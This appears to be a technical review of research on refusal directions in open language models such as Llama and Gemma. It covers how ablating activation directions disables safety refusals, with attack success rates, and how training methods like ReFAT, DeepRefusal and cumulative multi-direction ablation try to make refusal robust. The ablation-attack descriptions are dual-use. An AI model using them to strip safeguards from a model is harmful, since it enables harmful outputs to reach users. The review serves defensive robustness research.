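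To explain why different directions have the same effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked the 16,384 features at each of three layers in Gemma by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features per layer appeared in all 11 lists. They interpret these as a shared core, with a smaller set of features specific to particular topics or styles.

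The overlap is large, but some of it could come from the length of the lists. A feature that is never active on either set of prompts scores zero, and if such features fill the lower part of each list, the same ones may turn up in all 11. We therefore can't tell how large the core is from the overlap counts alone. Stronger evidence for the core is that Joad and colleagues could also induce refusal by adding directions made from just ten top-ranked features, while random features had a much weaker effect.

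### The knob comes apart under ablation

Ablation results are less uniform. Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from harmful requests and tested Gemma on prompts it had previously refused. It no longer refused any requests for hate speech or help with crimes. But it still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in four other groups: requests beyond its capabilities, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and requests that treated it as a person. Some refusals therefore don't depend on the direction needed for refusing harmful requests.

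They also tested each of the 11 directions on a combined set of prompts that the model refused. In Gemma, ablating any one of them turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, although adding any of them could make the model refuse almost everything. How can a direction be so effective when added and so ineffective when removed? Suppose refusal depends on the activation's component along u, and the intervention uses another direction b, both of length 1. Adding b at strength α raises that component by

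α (u · b)

while ablating b from an activation x lowers it by

(b · x)(u · b)

The researcher chooses α, but the model determines b · x. If u · b is 0.1 and b · x is 5, ablating b lowers the component along u by only 0.5, while adding b at a strength of 100 raises it by 10. So adding enough of a direction can induce refusal even if that direction barely overlaps with the one the model uses.

A weak ablation may only show that the researcher removed a poorly estimated direction, not that the other ten directions took over. Joad and colleagues derived one of their 11 directions from WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts with safety labels, and ablating it in Gemma removed 1.8% of refusals. Ablating a direction from another selection of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the same dataset removed 75.8%. The model was the same both times, so its internal redundancy can't explain the difference.

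They argue that a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds removes refusal broadly, which would support a shared core. But directions from mixed sets of 33 prompts, three of each kind, removed an average of 45.8% of Gemma's refusals over five random draws, and 73.6% in the best draw. The summary table lists 81.1% for the mixed direction, but the appendix attributes that figure to a different selection method, which favours short questions that the model refused plainly. So one direction can disable refusal across many kinds of request, but mixing the kinds evenly doesn't reliably produce such a direction.

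### Why removing one direction is still enough

Ablating a well-chosen direction weakens refusal far more than ablating most of those 11. Coalson and Hong ablated a difference-in-means direction and, separately, a direction trained by gradient descent in four ordinarily trained models. They sent each model 200 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Before the ablations, 1.0% to 2.5% of these requests succeeded.

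| Model | Attack success rate, difference-in-means direction ablated | Attack success rate, trained direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 44.0% |

The lower figures for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B might mean that these models keep some ability to refuse after losing a direction. But an attack can also fail because the answer is useless, and the size of the gap depends on the experiment. Using different requests and a different judge, Wollschläger and colleagues measured almost identical rates for the two Gemma models after ablating the difference-in-means direction, 78.6% for the 2B and 79.1% for the 9B. The evidence also comes from fairly small models. Coalson and Hong leave out models trained to reason before answering, and Joad and colleagues warn that much larger models may have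 more redundant internal circuitry.

Coalson and Hong conclude that whatever redundancy exists among refusal features is "not functional". Elsewhere they go further and describe ordinary training as producing a single direction whose suppression ends refusal. The ablations don't support the stronger version, because removing one direction can disable refusal under several arrangements that involve more than one:

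- The directions may feed a common total that has to reach a high threshold, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 5.
- They may form a chain. Joad and colleagues cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. If the second depends on the first, breaking either link ends the refusal.
- A dominant direction may do most of the work while others adjust it, as Pan and colleagues describe.
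- Different directions may handle different kinds of request. Removing one then ends refusals of one kind and leaves the rest, so a test set made up only of harmful requests could miss the directions that remain.

Backups may also exist but have little effect. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones, as a backup should. If Llama 3 8B has such features, they preserve very few refusals, since ablating one direction makes it comply with more than 90% of harmful requests.

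Even the weaker conclusion has a gap, because ablating one direction can disable two mechanisms at once. Suppose a model's activations have a component of 3 along each of two orthogonal directions on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and either component is enough to cause refusal. The difference in means is then (3, 3), and ablating that direction from an activation of (3, 3) leaves (0, 0), which disables both mechanisms. Gradient descent could find the same direction, since its ablation loss favours any direction whose ablation ends refusal.

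Ablating the diagonal works less well when requests produce different mixes of the two contributions. If one request produces (5, 1), the ablation leaves (2, −2), so part of the first contribution survives. Still, one successful ablation doesn't by itself show that a model lacks redundant mechanisms. For Gemma 2 2B, the better evidence against redundancy is the independent direction described earlier, which stays at nearly full strength when the difference-in-means direction is removed but doesn't stop the model from complying.

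### Where "several mechanisms" and "one knob" conflict

Wollschläger and colleagues argue that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, while Joad and colleagues describe a single control knob. Much of the evidence fits both accounts. In the toy model that refuses when two numbers add up to at least 5, ablating one axis leaves the other number at 4. Adding a third number, 40, that is unrelated to refusal makes the activation (4, 4, 40). Ablating the first axis then changes the activation's cosine similarity with the second axis only from 0.0990 to 0.0995, so the two axes are almost perfectly representationally independent. Yet they act as a single knob on the model's behaviour, because that behaviour depends only on the sum and raising either number has the same effect.

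Joint ablation doesn't distinguish the two readings either. If refusal depends on a single sum, removing more of its inputs lowers it further, so attack success should rise with each direction removed, as it did in Gemma 2 2B. A single sum is also consistent with the finding that different requests are sensitive to different directions in a cone. In the toy model, a request with activation (7, 1) gets an answer if we ablate the first axis but not if we ablate the second, and the reverse holds for (1, 7).

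The two groups disagree mainly about what the directions consist of. Joad and colleagues argue that refusal directions are different mixtures of a shared core of features, while Wollschläger and colleagues argue that theirs correspond to distinct concepts. They studied different directions, so both could be right about their own. Joad and colleagues' 11 directions represent different kinds of request and often overlap heavily, so ablating one immediately changes another's strength. Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions all concern harmful requests, and the search selected them so that ablating one would have little effect on the others.

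One could settle this by breaking the independent directions down into sparse autoencoder features and checking whether they use the same core, or by adding an independent direction while ablating the core and checking whether the direction still affects the output. Neither paper reports either experiment.

Having many independent refusal directions does not make a model robust if they all feed one sum, because an intervention on the sum could suppress them all. Only directions with separate routes to the output could survive that. As Coalson and Hong point out, ordinary safety training places no constraint on how a model organises refusal internally, so a model that acquires separate routes does so by chance.

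## Can training make refusal survive the loss of several directions?

It can, at least in one model. Coalson and Hong trained Llama 3 8B to give almost no harmful answers even after they removed ten refusal directions at once. They repeatedly removed every direction found so far, trained the model to refuse anyway, and searched for the next direction. But something they haven't identified must be preventing harmful answers when all ten are gone, so the result doesn't show that each of the ten can sustain refusal alone.

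### Hardening a model against the loss of one direction

Two earlier methods protect a model against losing a single direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. ReFAT trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. They fine-tuned three chat models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and a similar number of harmless requests paired with helpful answers. About half the time, they removed the difference-in-means direction while the model processed the harmful requests. Training gradually changes the activations, so they recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

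Fine-tuning with the refusal direction removed made attacks that ablate this direction much less effective. Their success rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B, and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Fine-tuning on the same data without removing the direction lowered the rates to 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, respectively. Removing the direction during training helped in all three models, though in Gemma the extra refusal examples alone account for most of the improvement.

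In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a related method called DeepRefusal. They compute one direction before training and keep it fixed, but ablate it at random layers and tokens during training. They select each layer with probability 0.5, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability, so on average the ablation affects a quarter of all layer-token pairs. They also train the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, after the first 20 to 25 tokens.

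They tested the hardened models by ablating the original direction and, separately, a direction recomputed in the hardened model:

| Model | Attack success rate before hardening | After hardening, original direction ablated | After hardening, recomputed direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

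In Llama 2 7B, ablating the original direction no longer has any effect, but ablating a new one disables refusal for more than a third of the requests. Training seems to have moved part of the refusal mechanism to a new direction without creating a full backup. The same thing happened in Llama 3 8B when Xie and colleagues lowered the ablation probability from 0.5 to 0.3. The attack success rate was then 11.1% with the original direction ablated and 73.5% with the recomputed one. Testing a hardened model therefore requires searching for new directions as well as ablating the ones used to harden it.

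Results for these methods vary between papers. Xie and colleagues also ablated directions built to be orthogonal or representationally independent, following Wollschläger and colleagues, and no attack succeeded on the hardened Llama 3 8B. But when Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal on the same base model, ablating a difference-in-means direction gave an attack success rate of 16.0%, and ablating a direction trained by gradient descent gave 37.5%.

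ReFAT has a similar problem. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, the resulting Llama 3 8B complied with 75.8% of harmful requests under ablation. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparisons because it has no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results, so the 10.4% figure comes only from the original paper.

Changing the training data may also help. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the weakness to refusals that keep starting with the same words. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the changes from learning the first token of a refusal explained the resulting refusal direction. Varied openings could spread those changes over more directions and make refusal harder to ablate. The case study covers only one model, but it suggests a reason ordinary training concentrates refusal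 in so few directions.

### Removing every direction found so far

DeepRefusal and ReFAT each remove one direction at a time, so the model can switch to another direction it already has or has just learned. Coalson and Hong block this by adding each new direction to a growing list and removing every direction on the list during training. Each round has three steps.

1. **Find a direction.** They search the current model by gradient descent, using the method of Wollschläger and colleagues but starting from the difference in means instead of a random direction. They discard candidates that are combinations of earlier directions and keep the one with the lowest loss.

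2. **Remove all directions found so far.** After k rounds of searching, they have directions r₁ to r_k. They remove the whole span by the joint ablation described earlier, with the orthonormal basis vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. For an activation h, this gives

   h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h

Qᵀh contains h's component along each basis vector. Multiplying by Q turns these components back into a vector, which they subtract from h at every layer and token.

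3. **Train the model to refuse anyway.** For a harmful request x and a refusal y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the safety loss is

   L(safe) = −Σₜ log f(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; r₁ … r_k removed)

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the refusal. The loss is low when the whole refusal is likely despite the ablation.

The safety loss alone could produce a model that refuses everything. For harmless requests, they therefore penalise any difference between the model in training, f, and the original model, f₀:

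L(util) = Σₜ KL( f₀(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ f(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

KL is the measure of difference between probability distributions that Arditi and colleagues used when selecting directions. The model runs without ablation here. The total loss is

L = L(safe) + λ L(util)

and λ sets how much weight the harmless requests get. In Gemma 2 2B, the compliance rate was only 40.8% with λ at 0, and rose to 94.5% with λ at 2. Coalson and Hong chose a λ of 1.

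Each round uses 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless requests. The original model usually wrote the target answers, because training on another model's refusals could teach it that model's style instead of a new way to refuse. The exception is Llama 2 7B, which already refused too many harmless requests, so Llama 3 8B wrote some of its answers.

They run ten rounds and keep the version with the lowest attack success rate on 50 held-out requests, even if it comes from an earlier round.

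In each round of this procedure, the search for a direction comes before training, so the tenth round trains the model to refuse without r₁ to r₁₀, and there is no later search for whatever replaced them. Harmful requests always run under ablation during training, so the safety loss never directly rewards the model for using the earlier directions. Only tests on the final model can show whether those directions still work after the later rounds or have faded.

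### Ten directions removed at once

In the cumulative test described earlier, Coalson and Hong used 200 harmful requests without jailbreaks. With all ten directions removed, the final Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to only 1% of them, compared with 97% for the control.

The control was another Llama 3 8B, trained the same way except that each round removed only the newest direction. That model could still use its earlier directions during training, so it never had to refuse without them. Both models had the same kind of data and the same number of rounds, so the difference must come mainly from removing the directions together.

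This is good evidence that joint ablation during training helps refusal survive the loss of several directions. But the comparison favours the main model, which was trained to refuse under joint ablation. The control was trained to refuse with only one direction ablated at a time, so its training never included the kind of ablation used in the test.

The test also covers only one model, Llama 3 8B, which Coalson and Hong chose because their method had given it the lowest attack success rate. They also ran some of their other tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but not the joint ablation of all ten directions.

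### Do the earlier directions still work?

Coalson and Hong tested whether the ten directions can still cause refusal by adding each one separately to the activations for 200 harmless requests. The final Llama 3 8B answers about 98% of such requests when no direction is added.

They ran the same test on the Gemma models. They also compared how strongly each direction appears on harmful and harmless requests, and counted the directions that were more active on harmful ones by a statistically significant margin:

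| Final model | Directions that push compliance below 80% | Below 50% | Below 10% | Significantly more active on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 of 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 of 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 of 10 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

So several directions survived later rounds of training, and a few can still cause refusal very effectively. But in every model, at least one of the ten directions fails even the mildest version of the addition test, and only two to four make the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

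The last column also makes the directions look more active than they are. In Llama 3 8B, r₁ to r₅ have cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations on harmful requests, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. For r₆ to r₁₀, the similarity on harmful requests is close to zero, yet at least three of the eight significant differences must involve these directions.

Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds lead the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that a single direction can't capture. The later directions might also be near-repeats of the earlier ones, which the loose requirement of linear independence allows. Subtracting a near-repeat's overlap with earlier directions before measuring it would leave only a tiny remainder, which might be unrelated to refusal.

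Under either explanation, removing r₆ to r₁₀ has little additional effect once r₁ to r₅ are gone. The result for ten directions may therefore be closer to a result for five. That would still be a large improvement over an ordinary model, which loses most of its refusals when one direction is removed.

The addition results also don't show whether the directions work independently of one another, or of the unidentified mechanism that takes over when all ten are removed. Coalson and Hong don't report adding one direction while removing the rest, and don't measure representational independence.

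### Jointly unnecessary is not individually sufficient

Coalson and Hong describe their goal as a set of directions that can each enforce refusal once the others are suppressed. The joint ablation supports a different claim, that the model can refuse without any of the ten. Two toy models illustrate the difference. Both refuse when a score reaches 5, and both have ten known directions and one unidentified mechanism, which adds 6 to the score on harmful requests. Each known direction also adds 6 in model A, but only 0.2 in model B. Both models still refuse when all ten directions are ablated, but only in model A can each known direction enforce refusal by itself.

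| Intervention on a harmful request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score 66, refuses | Score 8, refuses |
| Ablate one known direction | Score 60, refuses | Score 7.8, refuses |
| Ablate all ten known directions | Score 6, refuses | Score 6, refuses |
| Disable only the unidentified mechanism | Score 60, refuses | Score 2, complies |
| Leave only r₁ active | Score 6, refuses | Score 0.2, complies |

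Model A has eleven mechanisms that can each sustain refusal, while Model B depends entirely on one and fails open if that mechanism is lost. Both models behave the same way when the known directions are removed, individually or together. The addition test might not distinguish them either, because adding any known direction at a strength of 5 to a harmless request would make both models refuse.

Training this way could produce something like model B. In the tenth round, the model learns to refuse with all ten known directions removed, so the loss rewards only what lies outside their span. The test removes the same ten directions but uses different requests. If Coalson and Hong kept a version from an earlier round, it had learned to refuse with fewer directions removed. Success shows that the training carries over to new requests, but provides little evidence about what r₁ to r₁₀ contribute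 to refusal.

Removing the unidentified mechanism and leaving the ten directions in place would be more informative. The closest available test is a fresh search for refusal directions in the final models. Coalson and Hong did this in four models with both the difference in means and gradient descent, and ablated each new direction separately:

| Final model | Attack success rate, new difference-in-means direction ablated | Attack success rate, new trained direction ablated |
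|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Llama 3 8B, ablating one new direction led to harmful answers to 17.0% of the requests, while ablating all ten old directions did so for only 1%. The new direction therefore probably lies at least partly outside the span of the old ones, and may be part of the mechanism that took over from them. Ablating it left the old directions intact except for any overlap with it, yet they did not keep the model from answering those requests, which is direct evidence that they aren't always adequate backups.

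The old ten directions may still be enough to make the model refuse many other requests. The model still gave no harmful answer to 83% of requests, and the old directions could be the reason. But the unidentified mechanism might also involve more than the one new direction. Ablating the new direction together with the old ten would help distinguish these possibilities. If attack success then rose far above 17%, the old directions must have been responsible for many of the remaining refusals.

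The near-zero rates in the other three models are encouraging, since both searches had found directions that disabled refusal in the original versions. But refusal in these models could still have a single point of failure. If the later rounds do produce nonlinear mechanisms, as Coalson and Hong suggest, one such mechanism could sustain refusal even though no single direction could disable it.

Refusal can also survive these ablations without training against the loss of a direction. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), one of the methods that Coalson and Hong compare with their own, instead perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens. When they ablated newly found directions in models trained this way, attack success reached at most 13.5% in Llama 3 8B and 1.0% in Gemma 2 2B, slightly lower than with their own method. CAT did much worse in Gemma 2 9B, at 25.0%, and their own method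 had the lowest average across all four models, at 2.5% against 5.5% for CAT. Still, a low rate in any one model is weak evidence that the model has the several refusal directions that their method aims to create.

### Does the model actually refuse?

Coalson and Hong report only the attack success rate for the joint ablation, whereas Arditi and colleagues also reported a refusal rate. Some of the 99% of answers that weren't harmful could therefore not be refusals.

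Most of the answers are probably refusals, because the safety loss trains the model to write coherent refusals under this kind of ablation. The control model provides some further support, since it gave harmful answers to 97% of the requests after its own ten directions were removed. An ablation of this size therefore needn't destroy a model's ability to write, though removing the main model's ten directions could do more damage.

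Such damage may be a concern in Llama 3 8B. Yu and colleagues found that harmless requests in this model don't have components near zero along the refusal direction, so setting the component to zero creates an unusual state. In their early experiments, this considerably reduced performance. In their ablation attacks, they therefore set the component to its average on harmless requests. Coalson and Hong set it to zero, for up to ten directions at once.

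In the examples Yu and colleagues give, their hardened Llama 3 8B often began its answers under ablation in the same friendly, compliant tone as the original model, but then declined or explained why the request was harmful. These examples show that the model can refuse without its usual refusal direction, though they don't establish how often it does so.

Even a count of refusals wouldn't show whether the model is responding to the request or to the ablation. In Coalson and Hong's training, harmful requests always come with ablation and harmless ones never do, so the ablation itself could become a cue to refuse. If the network can detect that its activations have no component in the removed subspace, it can lower the safety loss by refusing whenever this happens, whatever the request. The final model also refuses harmful requests when nothing is ablated, so this can't be its only way of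 refusing, but it could explain some or all of the refusals under joint ablation.

Running harmless requests under the same joint ablation would test this. If the model answered them normally, it would still be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones without the ten directions, and the ablation would not have damaged its writing. If it refused them too, the 1% figure would be weak evidence of redundancy in ordinary use. Coalson and Hong measure compliance on harmless requests only without ablation or when adding a direction. ReFAT has a milder form of this imbalance, since half of its harmful examples run without ablation. DeepRefusal largely avoids it by ablating the direction on harmless examples too.

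### Removing neurons instead of directions

Coalson and Hong also tested their models by removing neurons (individual units in the network), which differed from the method used in training. Earlier studies had found that setting as few as 0.2% to 3% of a model's neurons to zero could remove nearly all of its safety behaviour. To find such neurons, Coalson and Hong scored each one by multiplying the size of its weights by the size of the activations feeding into it. Neurons that scored high on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones counted as safety neurons. Coalson and Hong tried 144 combinations of cut-offs for the two scores on each model, and measured the attack success rate and the accuracy on general tests after removing the selected neurons.

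Three of the four original models reached attack success rates of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy. The models trained for redundancy lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success first passed 85%. Llama 3 8B, the most robust of the original models, reached 88% attack success after a 13% accuracy loss, while its retrained version reached only 78% after a loss of nearly 25%.

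This time Coalson and Hong counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a refusal phrase, so gibberish counts as a success. This is the opposite bias from the joint ablation test. This scoring probably makes the retrained models look less robust than they are, because their refusals disappear only after removals that also damage their general abilities.

Coalson and Hong interpret the result as greater redundancy among neurons. It could also mean that refusal now shares more neurons with the model's general abilities. The procedure spares any neuron that scores high on harmless prompts, so it would have trouble removing a single refusal mechanism built mostly from shared neurons. Loosening the cut-offs enough to remove that mechanism would also remove neurons needed for ordinary answers, so accuracy would fall along with refusal. Refusal would then be harder to disable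 without harming the model, even though the model had no backup refusal mechanism.

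## What can make directions look independent when they are not?

Two refusal directions can pass most tests of independence and still belong to one mechanism, because intervening on a model changes the model being measured. Removing a direction can disable refusal through a route the model doesn't normally use, or cause later layers to compensate and hide the effect. The methods used to find directions and score answers can also give misleading results. Much of the evidence for these problems comes from tasks other than refusal, so it shows only that they could have affected the refusal studies.

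### Dormant pathways

A direction can control behaviour in an experiment without doing so in ordinary use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a toy network that turns a number x into three internal numbers and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ also equals x, but it does not affect the output. h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

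Suppose y is a refusal score, and x is 4 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. On the harmful request, ablating the h₃ axis changes (4, 0, 4) to (4, 0, 0), so the score falls from 4 to 0. Ablating v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the other two axes, instead subtracts (2, 2, 0) and leaves (2, −2, 4), so the score is again 2×(−2) + 4 = 0. This ablation leaves h₃ intact but changes h₂ to −2, a value it never normally has, which cancels the contribution from h₃.

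The network normally uses only one route from input to output, but by the usual tests v and the h₃ axis look like two independent refusal directions. They are orthogonal, ablating either leaves the component along the other unchanged, and adding either to a harmless request raises the score. Ablating both lowers the score to −4, a larger effect than ablating either alone.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In one of their sentences, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used gradient descent to find a direction inside one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Copying the component along this direction from a sentence with the names reversed weakened the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they first removed the part of the direction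 that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Copying the layer's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%, which suggests that the layer doesn't normally carry this information.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Activations naturally vary in ways that later computation ignores, so a direction the model uses may also have an ignored part. They apply the removal test to the h₃ axis of the toy network. Copying the component along this axis from an input of 5 to an input of 1 changes the output to 5, but only to 1.8 after the removal. The test therefore seems to reject the one axis that carries the signal.

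In that calculation, the remaining part of the axis is shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 again, so the counterexample disappears. But v also passes the rescaled test, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Copying along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so one that shifts the preference between names by nearly half still matters.

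Refusal directions lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely because earlier components can't bypass the stream. They found a direction there whose effect barely changed when they removed the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. This is reassuring, but gradient descent still selects refusal directions for their effect on the output, whether or not the model normally uses them. It helps to check whether ablating a direction pushes later components outside their usual range, as it does with h₂ in the toy network.

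### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, making an important direction look unnecessary. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, such as which sport a player was known for. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the most likely next token, and how far that score fell when they replaced the output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct contribution, even though the replacement also disrupted later layers that use the output.

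In their worked examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, and some MLP layers that normally lowered the token's score lowered it less. The model wasn't trained with parts of the network randomly switched off, so such training can't explain the repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour when they ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

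By one estimate, normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair that follows ablation. Before scoring the next token, a model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Ablation tends to shorten the vector, so this division amplifies whatever remains. Suppose a token has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing that head should lower the score to 9.5, but if normalisation amplifies the rest by 2%, the score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. This hides nearly 40% of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

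Neither paper tested refusal directions, but the dormant refusal features that Prakash and colleagues (2026) found may be a refusal-specific case. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continues research on the wider subject.

Self-repair can make two directions look like backups for each other when neither is. Suppose directions r and v each add 3 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score is at least 5. A third, unknown direction w adds 3 only if r or v is missing.

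| Directions ablated | Contributions of r, v and w | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | Refuses |
| r | 0, 3, 3 | 6 | Refuses |
| v | 3, 0, 3 | 6 | Refuses |
| r and v | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | Complies |
| r and w | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | Complies |

Neither r nor v can sustain refusal alone, but w compensates when either is ablated. Without the last row, r and v would seem redundant, because refusal survives the loss of either one but not both. To detect the compensation, one can ablate r while holding the outputs of later components at their values from an ordinary run, as Rushing and Nanda do in some of their experiments. Here that keeps w at 0, so the score falls to 3.

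Self-repair still makes refusal more robust if it works reliably, but a repair that responds to ablation may not respond to a jailbreak. If a jailbreak only halves r, w might not switch on, and the score would then be 4.5, which is too low for refusal. Coalson and Hong train a model to refuse under ablation, which could produce this kind of repair because their ablation always sets the components to exactly zero.

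### Stopping answers without causing refusal

Adding a direction can stop a model from answering without making it refuse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* with pairs of prompts that ask the same two-choice question. One prompt tells the model to answer, and the other tells it to withhold the answer for safety reasons. They can then copy activations from the run on either prompt into the run on the other.

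At the best layers in Qwen2.5-7B, copying the last token's activation from the answering run into the refusing run made the model answer correctly every time. Copying it the other way never produced a refusal, although at layer 26 it stopped all correct answers. Copying the last three positions in the same direction at layer 16 produced refusals in 84% of cases. But adding a fourth position eliminated the refusals and restored every answer, so copying more of the refusing run doesn't always produce more refusals.

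They then averaged the differences between refusing and answering runs and added this average direction to the answering run. At layer 16, adding half the average difference reduced correct answers from 100% to 0%. Explicit refusals reached 84% only at twice the average difference.

The asymmetry doesn't seem to come from overriding an instruction in general. When Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction to withhold with one to give the wrong answer, copying a single position worked in both directions. But their main experiments concern instructed withholding rather than ordinary refusal of harmful requests. They found a similar asymmetry in activations on harmful prompts, but only in a selected set where the model behaved consistently.

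Two directions can lower the answer rate for different reasons. One might cause refusal, while the other disrupts the choice of answer. The two could easily be independent, but only one would be a refusal direction. Treating every missing answer as a refusal allows this mistake, which Coalson and Hong avoid by counting refusal phrases.

The first token of an answer can wrongly suggest a refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions, described below, that made the model begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy" instead of "sorry". A score based on the first token would count these as steps towards refusal, so the final test has to use complete answers.

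A direction can also account for most of the difference between refusing and answering without controlling either. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average direction captured 72% to 81% of the squared differences at the three layers tested, but adding or removing it did not change the outputs. The average direction had no effect in the 32B model either, though Liu and colleagues may have tested it too early in the network, because copying whole activations in that model had an effect only at much deeper layers.

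### Training directions on the same answers

A search can find several versions of one mechanism because it rewards them all for producing the same text. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their shared target answers, which are 30 tokens long and were generated with the difference-in-means direction ablated.

Suppose a model has another refusal mechanism, and disabling it makes the model answer just as helpfully but begin with a warning. A direction for that mechanism would have a higher ablation loss than a variant of the difference-in-means direction, because the warning makes the answers match the targets less closely. The search would tend to choose the variant even though both directions disable refusal equally well.

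Requiring representational independence pushes the search away from directions it has already found, but the next direction it finds may still be part of the same mechanism. As an earlier example showed, two directions can meet this requirement even when both are inputs to a single sum.

Wu and colleagues raise a related objection to the fact-recall experiments by Makelov and colleagues, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Many directions might make a model produce one known answer without revealing how it normally recalls facts, so Wu and colleagues argue that directions need to be trained on many examples and tested on others.

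The refusal experiments largely meet this standard, since Wollschläger and colleagues trained on other datasets and tested on JailbreakBench. Their results show that the directions work on new requests, but not that training on different target answers would produce the same directions. The researchers suggest using more varied targets, or reinforcement learning in which a judge scores whatever the model writes. If these searches still found several independent directions, the shared targets would be a less likely explanation for the apparent independence.

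### Refusal that no list of directions captures

A single nonlinear rule can look like several mechanisms if we test it one direction at a time. Suppose a model computes two numbers for each request and refuses if the vector they form has a length of at least 3. Harmless requests produce (0, 0), while four harmful requests produce (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no refusal direction.

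Ablating the first axis makes the model answer the first two harmful requests, and ablating the second makes it answer the other two. The model uses one rule for all four requests, but these results make the axes look like separate mechanisms for different requests. Ablating the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 does not change the model's decisions, because it turns (5, 0) into (2.5, −2.5), which still has a length of about 3.5.

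Ablating both axes ends refusal here, but a similar rule could cover many more dimensions. If harmful activations were spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, removing ten would shorten them by only about 0.5%. Refusal could then survive ablating any few directions, even though it depended on a single rule. Coalson and Hong hypothesize that their training may produce nonlinear refusal.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues also suggests that refusal is distributed across positions in the prompt. They used pairs of harmful and harmless questions that differed in one key word. They copied activations from the harmful question into the harmless one, at one token position and three consecutive layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, at the tokens just after it. It weakened at later positions but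 partly returned at the last token.

Copying an activation also copies information about the harmful word, so some of these refusals may show only that the activation represents the harmful topic, not that it already encodes a decision to refuse. Even so, the experiment suggests that the last token may not contain everything relevant to refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues measure representational independence only at the last prompt token. Ablating r could change the cosine between v and the activations at earlier tokens, where it might affect the decision to refuse, while leaving the cosine at the last token almost unchanged. The two directions would then look independent even though they interact. Repeating the comparison at every prompt token would show whether this happens.

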